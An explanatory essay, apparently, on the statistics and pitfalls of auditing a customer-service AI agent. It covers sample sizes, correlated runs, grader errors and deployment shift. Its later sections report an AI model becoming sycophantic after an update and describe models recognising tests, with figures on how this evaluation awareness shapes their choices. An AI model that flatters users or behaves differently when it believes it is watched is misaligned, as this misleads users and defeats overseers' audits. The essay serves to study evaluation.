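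(1 − 0.001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 = 2,994.2, so the auditor needs 2,995 tests without an error. An agent with an error rate above the limit has an even smaller chance of passing.

A shortcut called the rule of three gives almost the same answer. The logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for a small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*, so *n* is about 3 ÷ *p*, or 3,000 here. Conversely, after *n* tests without an error, the auditor can claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 3 ÷ *n*. After 200 conversations without an error, the auditor can claim only that the rate is below 1.5%. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

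Looser limits need far fewer tests. If ordinary code blocks the late refunds and the limit for the remaining requests rises to 0.5%, 598 clean tests are enough. The rule's 1% limit for each language requires 299 clean tests per language. Only 2% of the shop's excluded requests are in Spanish, so a random sample of 2,995 would contain about 60 Spanish requests. The auditor therefore has to draw a separate Spanish sample. The shop receives only 100 excluded requests in Spanish a year, so the auditor would have to write most of that sample or accept a looser limit.

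### What the rule costs a good agent

An agent fails if it makes a single error in the 2,995 tests, even if the error was bad luck. An agent with a true error rate of 0.01%, a tenth of what the rule allows, has a 0.9999²⁹⁹⁵ = 74% chance of passing all of them. It has a 26% chance of failing even though it meets the requirement.

The auditor can make false fails rarer by allowing some errors and running more tests. If the rule allows one error, an agent at the limit passes with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹, which is the chance of no errors plus the chance of exactly one. This probability falls to 5% at about 4,740 tests. The same method gives the other rows below.

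| Errors allowed | Tests needed | Chance of failing with a true rate of 0.01% | Chance of failing with a true rate of 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 26% | 78% |
| 1 | About 4,740 | 8% | 69% |
| 2 | About 6,300 | 3% | 61% |
| 12 | About 19,400 | Almost 0 | 18% |

An agent with half the permitted error rate will probably fail any of the shorter tests. If the shop expects that error rate from its agent, it should either pay for the longest test or improve the agent first. The shop may also run out of real requests to test with, since it receives only 5,000 excluded ones a year.

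The auditor has to fix the number of allowed errors before testing starts. Suppose the shop plans a zero-failure test, sees one error and asks to extend the test to 4,740 under the one-error rule. An agent at the limit can now pass under either rule, so its chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%. The chance rises further, to 40% within ten attempts, if the shop can repeat the zero-failure test on fresh samples until the agent passes. A shop that tests every new release faces a similar problem.

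### Why repeated runs count for less

Writing scenarios takes time, so an auditor might write 300 and run each one ten times. If the 3,000 runs were independent and none failed, they would support the 0.1% limit. But the ten runs of a scenario are not independent, because they share the same customer message and order record. A phrase that misleads the agent once will probably mislead it again, and nine more correct answers to the same phrase add little information about how the agent handles other phrases.

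Statisticians measure this dependence as a correlation between runs of the same scenario, from 0 (independent) to 1 (always the same result). When errors are rare, a correlation of 0.3 means roughly that if the agent wrongly pays in one run of a scenario, it has a 30% chance of wrongly paying in any other run of that scenario. The auditor divides the number of runs by the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of runs per scenario and *ρ* is the correlation. Here the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 3,000 runs count as about 811 independent tests. By the rule of three, they support a limit of 0.37%, almost four times the limit the shop wants.

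Running each scenario more times adds little. If runs of the same scenario have a correlation of 0.3, 300 scenarios never count for more than 300 ÷ 0.3 = 1,000 tests, however many runs the auditor adds. Running 2,995 different scenarios once each is better, but they must differ in substance. If a program generates 3,000 scenarios from 30 templates, they may miss the same failures that the templates miss.

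The design effect is an approximation and is slightly conservative in this case. Suppose the agent pays 30% of the time on a few vulnerable scenarios and never on the others. Ten runs of a vulnerable scenario expose it 97% of the time. If all the runs are clean, the auditor can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of scenarios are vulnerable. The overall error rate is at most 30% of that share, or about 0.31%.

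The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption, and the auditor can't check it using a test without errors, because every run had the same result. The auditor could estimate it from an earlier version of the agent that did make errors. The true correlation may be higher. Under a standard model in which each task's chance of success comes from a beta distribution, the GPT-5 agent's results in the computer-use experiments by Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues imply a correlation of about 0.67. At that level, the 3,000 refund runs would count as only about 430 tests. However, those experiments used desktop tasks, which are very different from refund requests, and the GPT-5 agent failed far more often than the refund agent.

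### Benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., February 2026) separates two quantities that testers often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark. Generalised accuracy is its performance on all the questions that could have been in the benchmark. For the refund agent, benchmark accuracy is how well it handles the auditor's 300 scenarios, and generalised accuracy is how well it handles customers' requests. Enough repeated runs can establish benchmark accuracy almost exactly, but how well the auditor can estimate generalised accuracy also depends on how many scenarios they drew and how they drew them.

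Testers commonly report one average score and calculate its uncertainty by dividing the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of questions. According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the publication, this method gives valid margins for generalised accuracy (accuracy on similar questions in general) but makes them too wide for accuracy on the benchmark itself. Two models can therefore differ significantly on a benchmark even when the results do not show a difference in generalised accuracy. A shop choosing between two models needs the generalised comparison.

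Keller and colleagues recommend considering generalised linear mixed models, which are common in other fields but not in AI testing. In a simple version, the log-odds of a correct answer (the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) equal the AI model's ability minus the question's difficulty. The statistician treats the difficulties as random draws from a bell curve and estimates their spread. Keller and colleagues applied the method to 22 leading language models on the benchmarks GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. Its estimates of generalised accuracy were similar to those from ordinary averages, with narrower margins of error.

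Mixed models also separate variation between questions from variation between repeated answers to the same question. The tested models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about tables and the other about whether arguments are logically valid. On the table problems, the models tended to be consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than on others. On the logic problems, results varied less between questions and more between runs of the same question. A tester with money for 1,000 more runs should therefore spend it on new questions for the table task, while repeats would be more informative for the logic task.

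NIST also found that GPQA-Diamond's human-assigned difficulty labels were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models. An auditor should likewise be wary of testing only the refund requests that look hard to people.

The narrower margins depend on extra assumptions, such as the bell curve. These assumptions are fairly easy to check when models get 17% of answers wrong. But a refund test with one error in 4,740 conversations gives a mixed model almost nothing to fit, so any extra precision would come mainly from the assumptions. For a limit as low as 0.1%, counting errors across independent scenarios is safer.

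### When an automated grader makes mistakes

All these calculations assume that the auditor recognises every error. The grading model in the earlier example catches 90% of wrong refunds but also flags 1% of correct refusals, so an agent at the 0.1% limit produces only slightly more flags than a perfect agent. The auditor would need about 82,000 conversations to tell the two apart with 95% confidence while giving the perfect agent an 80% chance of passing.

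Even that assumes the auditor knows the grader's error rates exactly. The two agents' flag rates differ by only 0.09 percentage points, so the auditor would have to know the false alarm rate to within perhaps 0.05 points. Measuring the rate that precisely would take about 150,000 correct refusals that people had checked.

Rechecking every flag takes much less work. With the false alarms removed, the auditor sees errors at 90% of their true rate, so the claim needs 3,328 clean tests instead of 2,995. People would have to recheck about 33 false alarms in that sample.

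The grader's 90% catch rate now matters most, and it is hard to measure because real wrong refunds are rare. Testers can write examples, but those may be easier to spot than the agent's own mistakes. If the grader catches only half of wrong refunds, 3,328 clean tests support a limit of 0.18%. The auditor can reduce this risk by having people read a random sample of conversations that the grader passed, though a small sample will rarely contain a missed error.

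### Reusing a test set

Suppose the agent makes ten errors on 3,000 requests, and the shop's engineers read those conversations and add an instruction for each error. A second test on the same requests may produce no errors. If the new instructions work only for those ten requests, the agent will still make about ten errors on a fresh sample of 3,000. The auditor should let the engineers study a test set that the agent has failed, but use a new one for the next verdict.

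A test set can also leak into a model's training data, particularly if it is public. NIST started an evaluation programme in July 2026 that hides its test data from developers for this reason, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. The refund auditor could likewise keep the scenarios from the shop. But the model provider receives all of the auditor's test messages, so the auditor also needs an agreement that the provider will not train on them.

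### Harms too rare to test for

Each tenfold cut in the permitted failure rate requires about ten times as many tests. To show that the agent reveals another customer's address no more than once in a million conversations, the shop needs about three million tests with no failures. At 10 cents per conversation, these would cost $300,000, not including the cost of checking the results.

Engineers met this limit long before language models existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA considered software with a permitted failure probability between one in ten million and one in a billion for missions of one to ten hours. Even the loosest requirement, one in ten million for a one-hour mission, would take about 30 million hours of testing without a failure, or 3,400 years on one machine. They concluded that statistical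 methods cannot establish reliability at these levels.

They also examined two possible shortcuts. Reliability growth models predict future failures from past failures and repairs, but they too need excessive testing. Fault-tolerant designs run several versions of a program written by separate teams, so that one can work when another fails. If two versions each failed independently once in 10,000 cases, both would fail together once in 100 million. But the failures may not be independent, because separate teams can make the same mistakes, and showing that they don't would take as much testing as before. The same objection applies if the shop adds a second language model to check the first and multiplies their error rates, because both models may misread the same message.

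A system may still meet a standard even if no one can prove that it does. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recall that requirements for a failure probability below one in a billion per hour prompted their original work. The resulting paper, *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, argued that such requirements are more often beyond what engineers can demonstrate than beyond what they can achieve. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the levels that science can justify "relatively modest". For the leak of addresses, the auditor therefore has to rely mainly on evidence other than tests.

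### What 270 million driverless miles can show

The best-known example of these calculations is *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, which calculates how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. By the zero-failure rule, a self-driving fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

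More ambitious claims require much more driving. To estimate a death rate of that size to within 20%, researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles. To show that a fleet with a 20% lower death rate is safer, they would need about 5 billion miles for an even chance of success and more than 11 billion for an 80% chance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not use test driving to establish safety with respect to deaths before releasing the cars.

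By the end of June 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost the distance in the RAND calculation. But that calculation assumes no deaths, and a single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. Waymo reports fatal crashes together with those causing serious injury, and acknowledges that it has not driven far enough to compare deaths separately. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have had only about three deaths over the same distance.

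The mileage is much better evidence about common harms. Waymo had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. The human rate is adjusted upward because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without the adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%. The figures also imply that about three Waymo cars were in crashes with serious injuries or deaths, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers. An independent study of roughly 50 million miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

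These results apply to the places where the cars drove, and Waymo's comparison covers only city streets, not freeways, in five metropolitan areas that get little snow. Waymo also combines every software release, because dividing the miles among releases would leave too few for each. But the zero-failure calculation assumes a system that does not change. Lorenzo Strigini makes this point about the RAND report in a message quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, though he agrees with the report's conclusion. If a new release were more dangerous, hundreds of millions of miles with older software could hide the change for some time. Waymo therefore reviews each release separately before using it on the road.

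### Forecasting rare behaviour from smaller tests

Researchers have recently developed methods for studying rare failures without waiting for them to occur. These methods rely on the fact that a language model can have a small but measurable chance of failing on a request it almost always answers correctly.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate this chance for each request in a test set and look at how the highest values grow with the number of requests. Suppose the worst request in 100 has a one in 10,000 chance (10⁻⁴) of producing a wrong refund, and the worst in 1,000 has a one in 1,000 chance (10⁻³). Ignoring the minus sign, the exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If it shrinks by a quarter with every tenfold increase in requests, it will be 2.25 for the worst request in 10,000 and about 1.69 for the worst in 100,000. That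 last request would have about a 2% chance of producing a wrong refund, although the auditor has tested only 1,000 requests and may not have seen any wrong refunds.

The researchers fit a line to the ten highest values, using a result from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. They tested this method mainly on 2024 Anthropic models, using requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts for the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 requests, based on samples of 100 to 1,000, came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, while forecasts from a simpler method that assumed a bell curve were too low 72% of the time.

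A forecast that is wrong by a factor of ten could turn a comfortable pass into a clear failure, so it cannot replace the 95% confidence in the shop's rule. The method also assumes that test requests and real requests come from the same distribution, and that the pattern among the ten highest values continues beyond the data. Neither assumption holds if customers adapt. The shop's 1,000 test requests may include nothing like a story that customers start sharing online next month. Jones and colleagues say they did not study such shifts, and they checked forecasts over at most a thousandfold increase in scale.

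Another group of methods measures the chance of failure on one request with less computation. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) began by showing how many failures a test can miss when it checks only one answer per request. They gave five small models 313 harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it always chose its most likely words, but it complied at least once with 74% of them when the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each.

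Importance sampling can estimate a rare failure rate without needing 10,000 samples. Testers alter the model's internal activity so that it misbehaves more often, draw answers from the altered model and correct for the change. If a harmful answer is 500 times as likely from the altered model as from the original, it counts as 1/500 of a failure. If 25 of 500 answers are harmful and each has that weight, the estimated failure rate is (25 ÷ 500) ÷ 500, or one in 10,000. At that rate, ordinary sampling would probably find no failures in 500 answers. In one set of experiments, importance sampling matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

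The correction is right on average only if the altered model can produce every kind of failure that the original can. If it rarely produces one kind, a modest sample will probably miss that kind and the estimate will be too low. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 can also create an apparent failure rate of that size by itself. Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewording of a request could change its failure rate by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate rate for one message is a poor guide to the rate for others.

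Researchers are still refining these methods. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) also uses an altered model and notes that the search may reveal specific ways the original can fail. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) does not use a second model. Its method generates many answers in parallel, pausing at intervals to shift computing effort towards the partial answers that seem most likely to end in failure. It weights each partial answer so that this shift does not inflate the final estimate.

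The shop's auditor probably cannot use most of these techniques, because they require access to the model's internal activity or exact word probabilities, which providers of rented models often withhold. The auditor can still estimate failure rates for individual requests by running each one many times, and use a forecast as a warning. If the forecast is that the worst request in a year's traffic will often get a wrong refund, the shop has good reason to fix the agent before paying for 2,995 tests. A low forecast is weaker evidence, because it depends on the auditor having already found the right kinds of request.

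## Why results from a test environment may not hold in deployment

If the refund agent gets through 2,995 conversations without a wrong refund, the shop can claim an error rate of at most 0.1% for requests like those in the sample, handled by the version the auditor tested. But the shop needs to know the error rate for next month's requests, which may come from different customers and be handled by a different version. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, drew on three workshops and 87 papers for NIST. They consider tests before release valuable but note that most take place in controlled environments, which cannot account for real-world dynamics. Running more tests of the same kind does not solve this problem, because it only gives a more precise error rate for the sampled kind of request and the tested version.

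### Live inputs differ from test inputs

Distribution shift can cause an agent that passed the test to exceed the error limit in deployment, even if the agent stays the same. Suppose the agent wrongly pays 0.02% of plain late requests and 1% of those with an invented fault report. If invented reports make up 5% of the test sample, the overall error rate is 95% × 0.02% + 5% × 1% = 0.069%, which is within the limit. If they make up 20% of live requests, the rate is 80% × 0.02% + 20% × 1% = 0.216%, more than twice the limit.

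An auditor who knows the mix of cases in deployment can reweight the test results to match it. Reweighting does not help if the correct answer changes, for example because the shop starts selling second-hand kettles and a scratch no longer counts as a fault. It also cannot account for behaviour missing from the test sample. Vadlamani and colleagues give the example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016 and withdrew within a day, after users got it to post offensive messages.

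Epic, which sells software for patient records, supplied American hospitals with a model from an earlier generation of AI that scored patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition higher than one without it, so guessing would achieve 0.5. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. The model flagged 18% of the stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 in which the patient had sepsis. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one who had it.

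Epic and the Michigan researchers also defined sepsis differently, so the change of patients was probably not the only cause. The timing of the scores mattered too. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran and colleagues found an AUC of 0.87 using scores from the whole hospital stay. It fell to 0.62 when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53 with only those from before a clinician ordered a blood culture. The model seems to have relied partly on signs that staff already suspected sepsis. Epic has since revised the model and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data.

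A test of the refund agent could have the same flaw. If the auditor's copy of the order database contains corrected delivery dates, while the live database contains only what the courier has entered so far, the agent will have better information in the test than in deployment.

Tests can also make a system look worse than it is, so auditors cannot assume that test results are always too favorable. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in real use, on long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide how to respond. All six models succeeded less often in the tests than in comparable real situations. Real and test situations are hard to match exactly, so some of the difference may come from harder test cases.

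### People and workflow differ

A system's test score may be a poor predictor of how well people will do with it. In laboratory tests, Google's model for detecting diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina was about as accurate as specialists. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede et al., 2020) is a study of the model's use at 11 clinics in Thailand.

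In the first six months, the system rejected 393 of 1,838 images, or 21%, because their quality was too low. Many clinics could not properly darken a room for photography. Patients with rejected images had to be referred to a specialist elsewhere, even when nurses saw no sign of disease, and some nurses discouraged patients from taking part because the trip could be a hardship. Slow internet connections also delayed results that were supposed to take seconds.

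The model may have been as accurate as its developers thought. In a later study of more than 7,600 patients in Thailand's national screening programme, Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2022) reported an accuracy of about 95%. The laboratory tests measured accuracy on usable photographs, but could not measure how often nurses would be able to take one or what happened to patients when they couldn't. Mökander and colleagues warn that examining technical parts separately can miss important dynamics of the larger system.

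A newer field study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), shows how much a tool's results depend on how an organisation introduces it. The study followed 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi. A language model checked clinicians' notes and showed a red alert when it found a serious problem. For clinicians without access, the software generated the same alerts but hid them.

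At first, roughly 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red alert, so providing the tool had made little difference. The clinics then appointed colleagues to promote it, measured how clinicians used it and gave them feedback. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red alert fell to about 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed near 40% among the others. Over the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors than those without it. The model was the same before and after the campaign, so no test of the model alone could have predicted the difference. OpenAI, which supplied the model, helped to run the study.

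Tests with simulated users may not reveal the problems real people have with an AI system. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave medical scenarios to 1,298 members of the public and asked them what might be wrong. The language models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when working alone, but people who consulted them did so in less than 34.5% of cases, no better than people who used their usual sources. Participants often left out important details and did not always adopt the models' correct suggestions. When the researchers replaced the participants with simulated patients, the results did not predict how real people would do.

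The models in that experiment date from 2024, and newer ones may generate better questions. But many tests of customer-service agents, including *τ-bench*, also use a language model to play the customer. This simulated customer will usually give the order number when asked, while a real customer may send a photograph of the product, give the number of a different order or stop replying.

### Models with equal scores diverge in use

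A training process is underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on the test but behave differently elsewhere. Which of these models the developer gets may depend on chance, and the test results do not show which one it is.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022) showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that models with similar test results can perform differently on other kinds of data. They repeatedly trained the same kind of model on the same data, changing only the random seed, which sets details such as the network's starting weights. The accuracy of their image classifiers varied by only about a tenth of a percentage point on ordinary test photographs, but by more than ten times as much on pixelated versions. Models for detecting diabetic eye disease also differed more on images from a type of camera that was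 missing from the training data.

Test results may not hold in deployment because an agent can reach the same answers by relying on different patterns in the data. Suppose nearly every honest fault report in a shop's records is long, and nearly every dishonest one is short. An agent that judges what the report says and one that relies mostly on its length could get the same test score. Their answers will differ when a dishonest customer writes a long report.

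Two versions of the agent can therefore get the same test score but differ enough in live use to change the audit's result. Suppose each wrongly pays 0.05% of excluded requests written in a single language, and the test contains only such requests. In live use, 5% of requests mix two languages. The first version handles these as well as the rest, but the second wrongly pays 4% of them. The second version's live error rate is 95% × 0.05% + 5% × 4% ≈ 0.25%, while the first version's stays at 0.05%.

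D'Amour and colleagues recommend looking for such differences with stress tests, which deliberately change conditions that matter in use. The refund auditor could rewrite the same requests with spelling mistakes, in mixed languages or at three times the length. It is hard to know which changes to try, but the shop's staff can help. The auditor also has to repeat the stress tests if the provider retrains the model, because the new version could get the same overall score but do worse on them.

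### The system changes its surroundings

In an ordinary test, the agent's answer to one request does not affect the next, but in deployment it can. Customers respond to the agent's decisions, and companies often feed those decisions back into the system.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) analyses how predictive policing software can influence the crime records it learns from. In a simplified version, two districts have equal crime, but police records start at 60 crimes in one and 40 in the other. Each day, the software sends the patrol to the district with more recorded crime, and officers record one crime wherever they go. After 100 days, the records show 160 crimes in the first district and still 40 in the second. If an auditor checks the forecasts against these records, the software appears to have been right every day, because police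 recorded crime only where it sent them.

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To Predict and Serve?*, applied a published policing algorithm to drug crime records from Oakland, California. Survey data suggested that drug use was similar across racial groups, but the algorithm would have directed police to Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents. When the researchers added 20% more recorded crime in the targeted areas, to simulate what extra patrols might find, the algorithm predicted an increasingly high likelihood of crime there. This simulation used real records and shows how predictions and patrols could reinforce each other, but it doesn't measure the size of the effect in any city.

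The shop could create a similar loop by giving the agent its past decisions as examples. A wrong refund would then become a precedent for later decisions. If the auditor also grades new decisions against past ones, the agent's accuracy will appear to improve as the mistake spreads.

Customers can also create a feedback loop by telling each other what works. Suppose five people in the first month use a story that persuades the agent to pay, and the number doubles each month. In the sixth month, 160 people will use it, more than a third of the roughly 417 excluded requests the shop receives in a month. A test sample drawn before release could fairly represent the first month's requests and still badly underestimate how many use the story by the sixth.

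### The provider serves a different version

A provider can run a model in different ways under the same name. It may store the weights with fewer digits to save memory (quantisation), change the settings that control how the software picks words, or introduce a bug. Any of these may alter some answers and leave most the same, and the customer sees only the model's name.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, used a statistical test to check whether two sets of answers come from the same source. The test measures how similar two answers are, for example by counting the positions at which their texts match. It adds together the average similarity within each set, then subtracts twice the average similarity between the sets. If both sets come from the same model, the result should be close to zero.

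Suppose the only possible answers are "approve" and "refuse", and two answers score 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The tested version approved a borderline request 30% of the time, and the live version approves it 50% of the time. Two answers from the tested version match with probability 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58, two from the live version with probability 0.5, and one from each with probability 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.5. Adding the two same-version probabilities and subtracting twice the cross-version probability gives 0.58 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.08. The tester then works out how often chance alone would produce a result that large.

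With about ten answers per prompt, the method had at least a 77% chance of detecting each of at least half of the changes the researchers had made deliberately. The researchers then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed statistically from those of the weights Meta had published. At the usual 5% false alarm rate, chance would explain only one or two. Test results for the published model may therefore not apply to these services, although their answers were not necessarily worse.

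The researchers could use the published weights as a reference, but the refund auditor has no such reference for a closed model. The auditor can instead keep the answers from the original test and repeat some of the prompts later. If the agent approved a borderline request in 30 of 100 runs during the test and in 50 of 100 a month later, chance would produce a gap that large only about four times in 1,000. Borderline requests work best because a small change in the model is more likely to affect them.

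Providers can also serve the wrong version by mistake. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes bugs that reduced the quality of its models' answers in August and September 2025. One bug sent some requests to servers set up for a different kind of request, and it affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on August 31. Anthropic's own tests did not detect the problem users were reporting, partly because the model often recovered from isolated mistakes.

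### The tests omit what matters

A test can represent live use well and still measure the wrong things. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened with an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on April 25, 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive decisions.

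OpenAI added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes this and other changes weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy. People tend to like agreement, so a model that learns from their ratings can learn to agree too much.

The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of trial users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. The company released the update because of the positive results, and later called this the wrong decision.

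The trial took place in real use with customers, and it did not reveal the problem either. It measured success largely by what users preferred, which had also pushed the model towards flattery. The shop would make the same mistake if it judged its agent by customer satisfaction, because customers who receive refunds they aren't entitled to will probably be satisfied.

The expert testers had a vague concern, but OpenAI had no rule for weighing it against good test results. OpenAI said afterwards that it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when the evidence was qualitative. An auditor should therefore ask what people noticed that the tests don't measure, and who has the authority to delay a release because of it.

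### Volkswagen's emissions software

We have assumed so far that the system behaves the same way whether or not someone is testing it. Volkswagen's diesel cars behaved differently during the official emissions test because engineers had written software that recognised it.

Laboratories test emissions by running a car on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds. In a September 2015 notice of violation, the US Environmental Protection Agency said that Volkswagen's software checked the car's steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. When these matched the official test, the software ran the emissions controls fully. On the road, it reduced their effectiveness, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

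The cars would have passed the laboratory test however many times it was repeated. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring emissions while driving the cars on ordinary roads. In their 2014 report, one Volkswagen exceeded the emissions limit by 15 to 35 times and another by 5 to 20 times, though both had passed in the laboratory. The researchers could not tell from their measurements that the software was responsible, but they showed that the laboratory results did not reflect the cars' emissions on the road.

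Vadlamani and colleagues also mention a similar dispute that predates the Volkswagen case, in which Pendragon Software accused Sun Microsystems in the 1990s of engineering its product to do well on the CaffeineMark benchmark. In both cases, people allegedly wrote the special behaviour, so an inspector could in principle find it in the code. But a language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

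### How researchers measure evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Language models learn from text that includes descriptions of AI tests, and their training often involves exercises that resemble tests. Test requests can also contain simple clues, such as perfectly tidy files or a moral dilemma with no background.

Researchers have several ways to measure this awareness.

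| Method | What it can detect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Look for mentions of a test in the model's replies and written reasoning | Awareness that the model puts into words | It misses unwritten awareness, and providers may show only a summary of the reasoning |
| Ask the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test | Recognition when someone raises the question | The question may create the suspicion |
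| Give the model transcripts to sort into tests and real use | Its ability to tell the two apart | The model may never think about this during a task |
| Examine the model's internal activity | Awareness that the model does not put into words | It needs privileged access, and the tool may pick up features of the test that do not affect the model |

Models already do well at telling transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, found an AUC of 0.83 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 0.92 for people. Researchers often study a model's internal activity with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the numbers inside the network. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites work in which such probes could distinguish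 test-like contexts from ordinary ones.

Different ways of measuring whether a model recognizes that it is being tested can show opposite trends. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes tests of two Anthropic models by the UK government's AI Security Institute. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time, and its successor, Opus 4.6, did so 45.5% of the time. But the share of conversations in which the model mentioned being tested without being asked fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. An auditor who looked only for these spontaneous mentions would have concluded that awareness was falling.

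Even accounts of the same testing can differ. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research institute IAPS, gives the same figures for spontaneous mentions but says the two models correctly identified tests 72% and 80% of the time. The accounts may use different measures, so a percentage is hard to interpret unless the report explains how the testers obtained it.

Recent figures are generally much higher than early ones. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025), a talk for Apollo Research, which tests AI models, reported rates of 1% to 2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for experimental models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation,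 a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its chain of thought (the text of its reasoning) that evaluators were reading it.

The 96% figure is the share of tests in which the model considered that it might be in a test, not the share it correctly identified as tests. It may often have rejected the possibility or remained unsure. The figure also needs a comparison with real use. If the model considered the same possibility in 90% of real conversations, that would hardly distinguish tests from real use. If the rate in real conversations were only 4%, the thought would be 24 times as common in tests, and a model that acted on it could behave quite differently in the two settings.

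### Whether awareness changes behaviour

A model can recognise that it is being tested and still behave as it otherwise would. The LessWrong user cheema (2026) calls this "evaluation invariance" in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. If a model has this property, its awareness of tests does not distort the audit's results, however often it recognises them.

Anthropic has tried to find out when a model's awareness of being tested affects its decisions. In its tests of Mythos 5.2, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript, and a second model scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal evidence linked awareness of the test to a specific choice. Mythos 5.2 scored that high in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. As cheema points out, Anthropic did not report how the model's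 behaviour changed or by how much. Mentioning the test and avoiding a harmful action could count equally.

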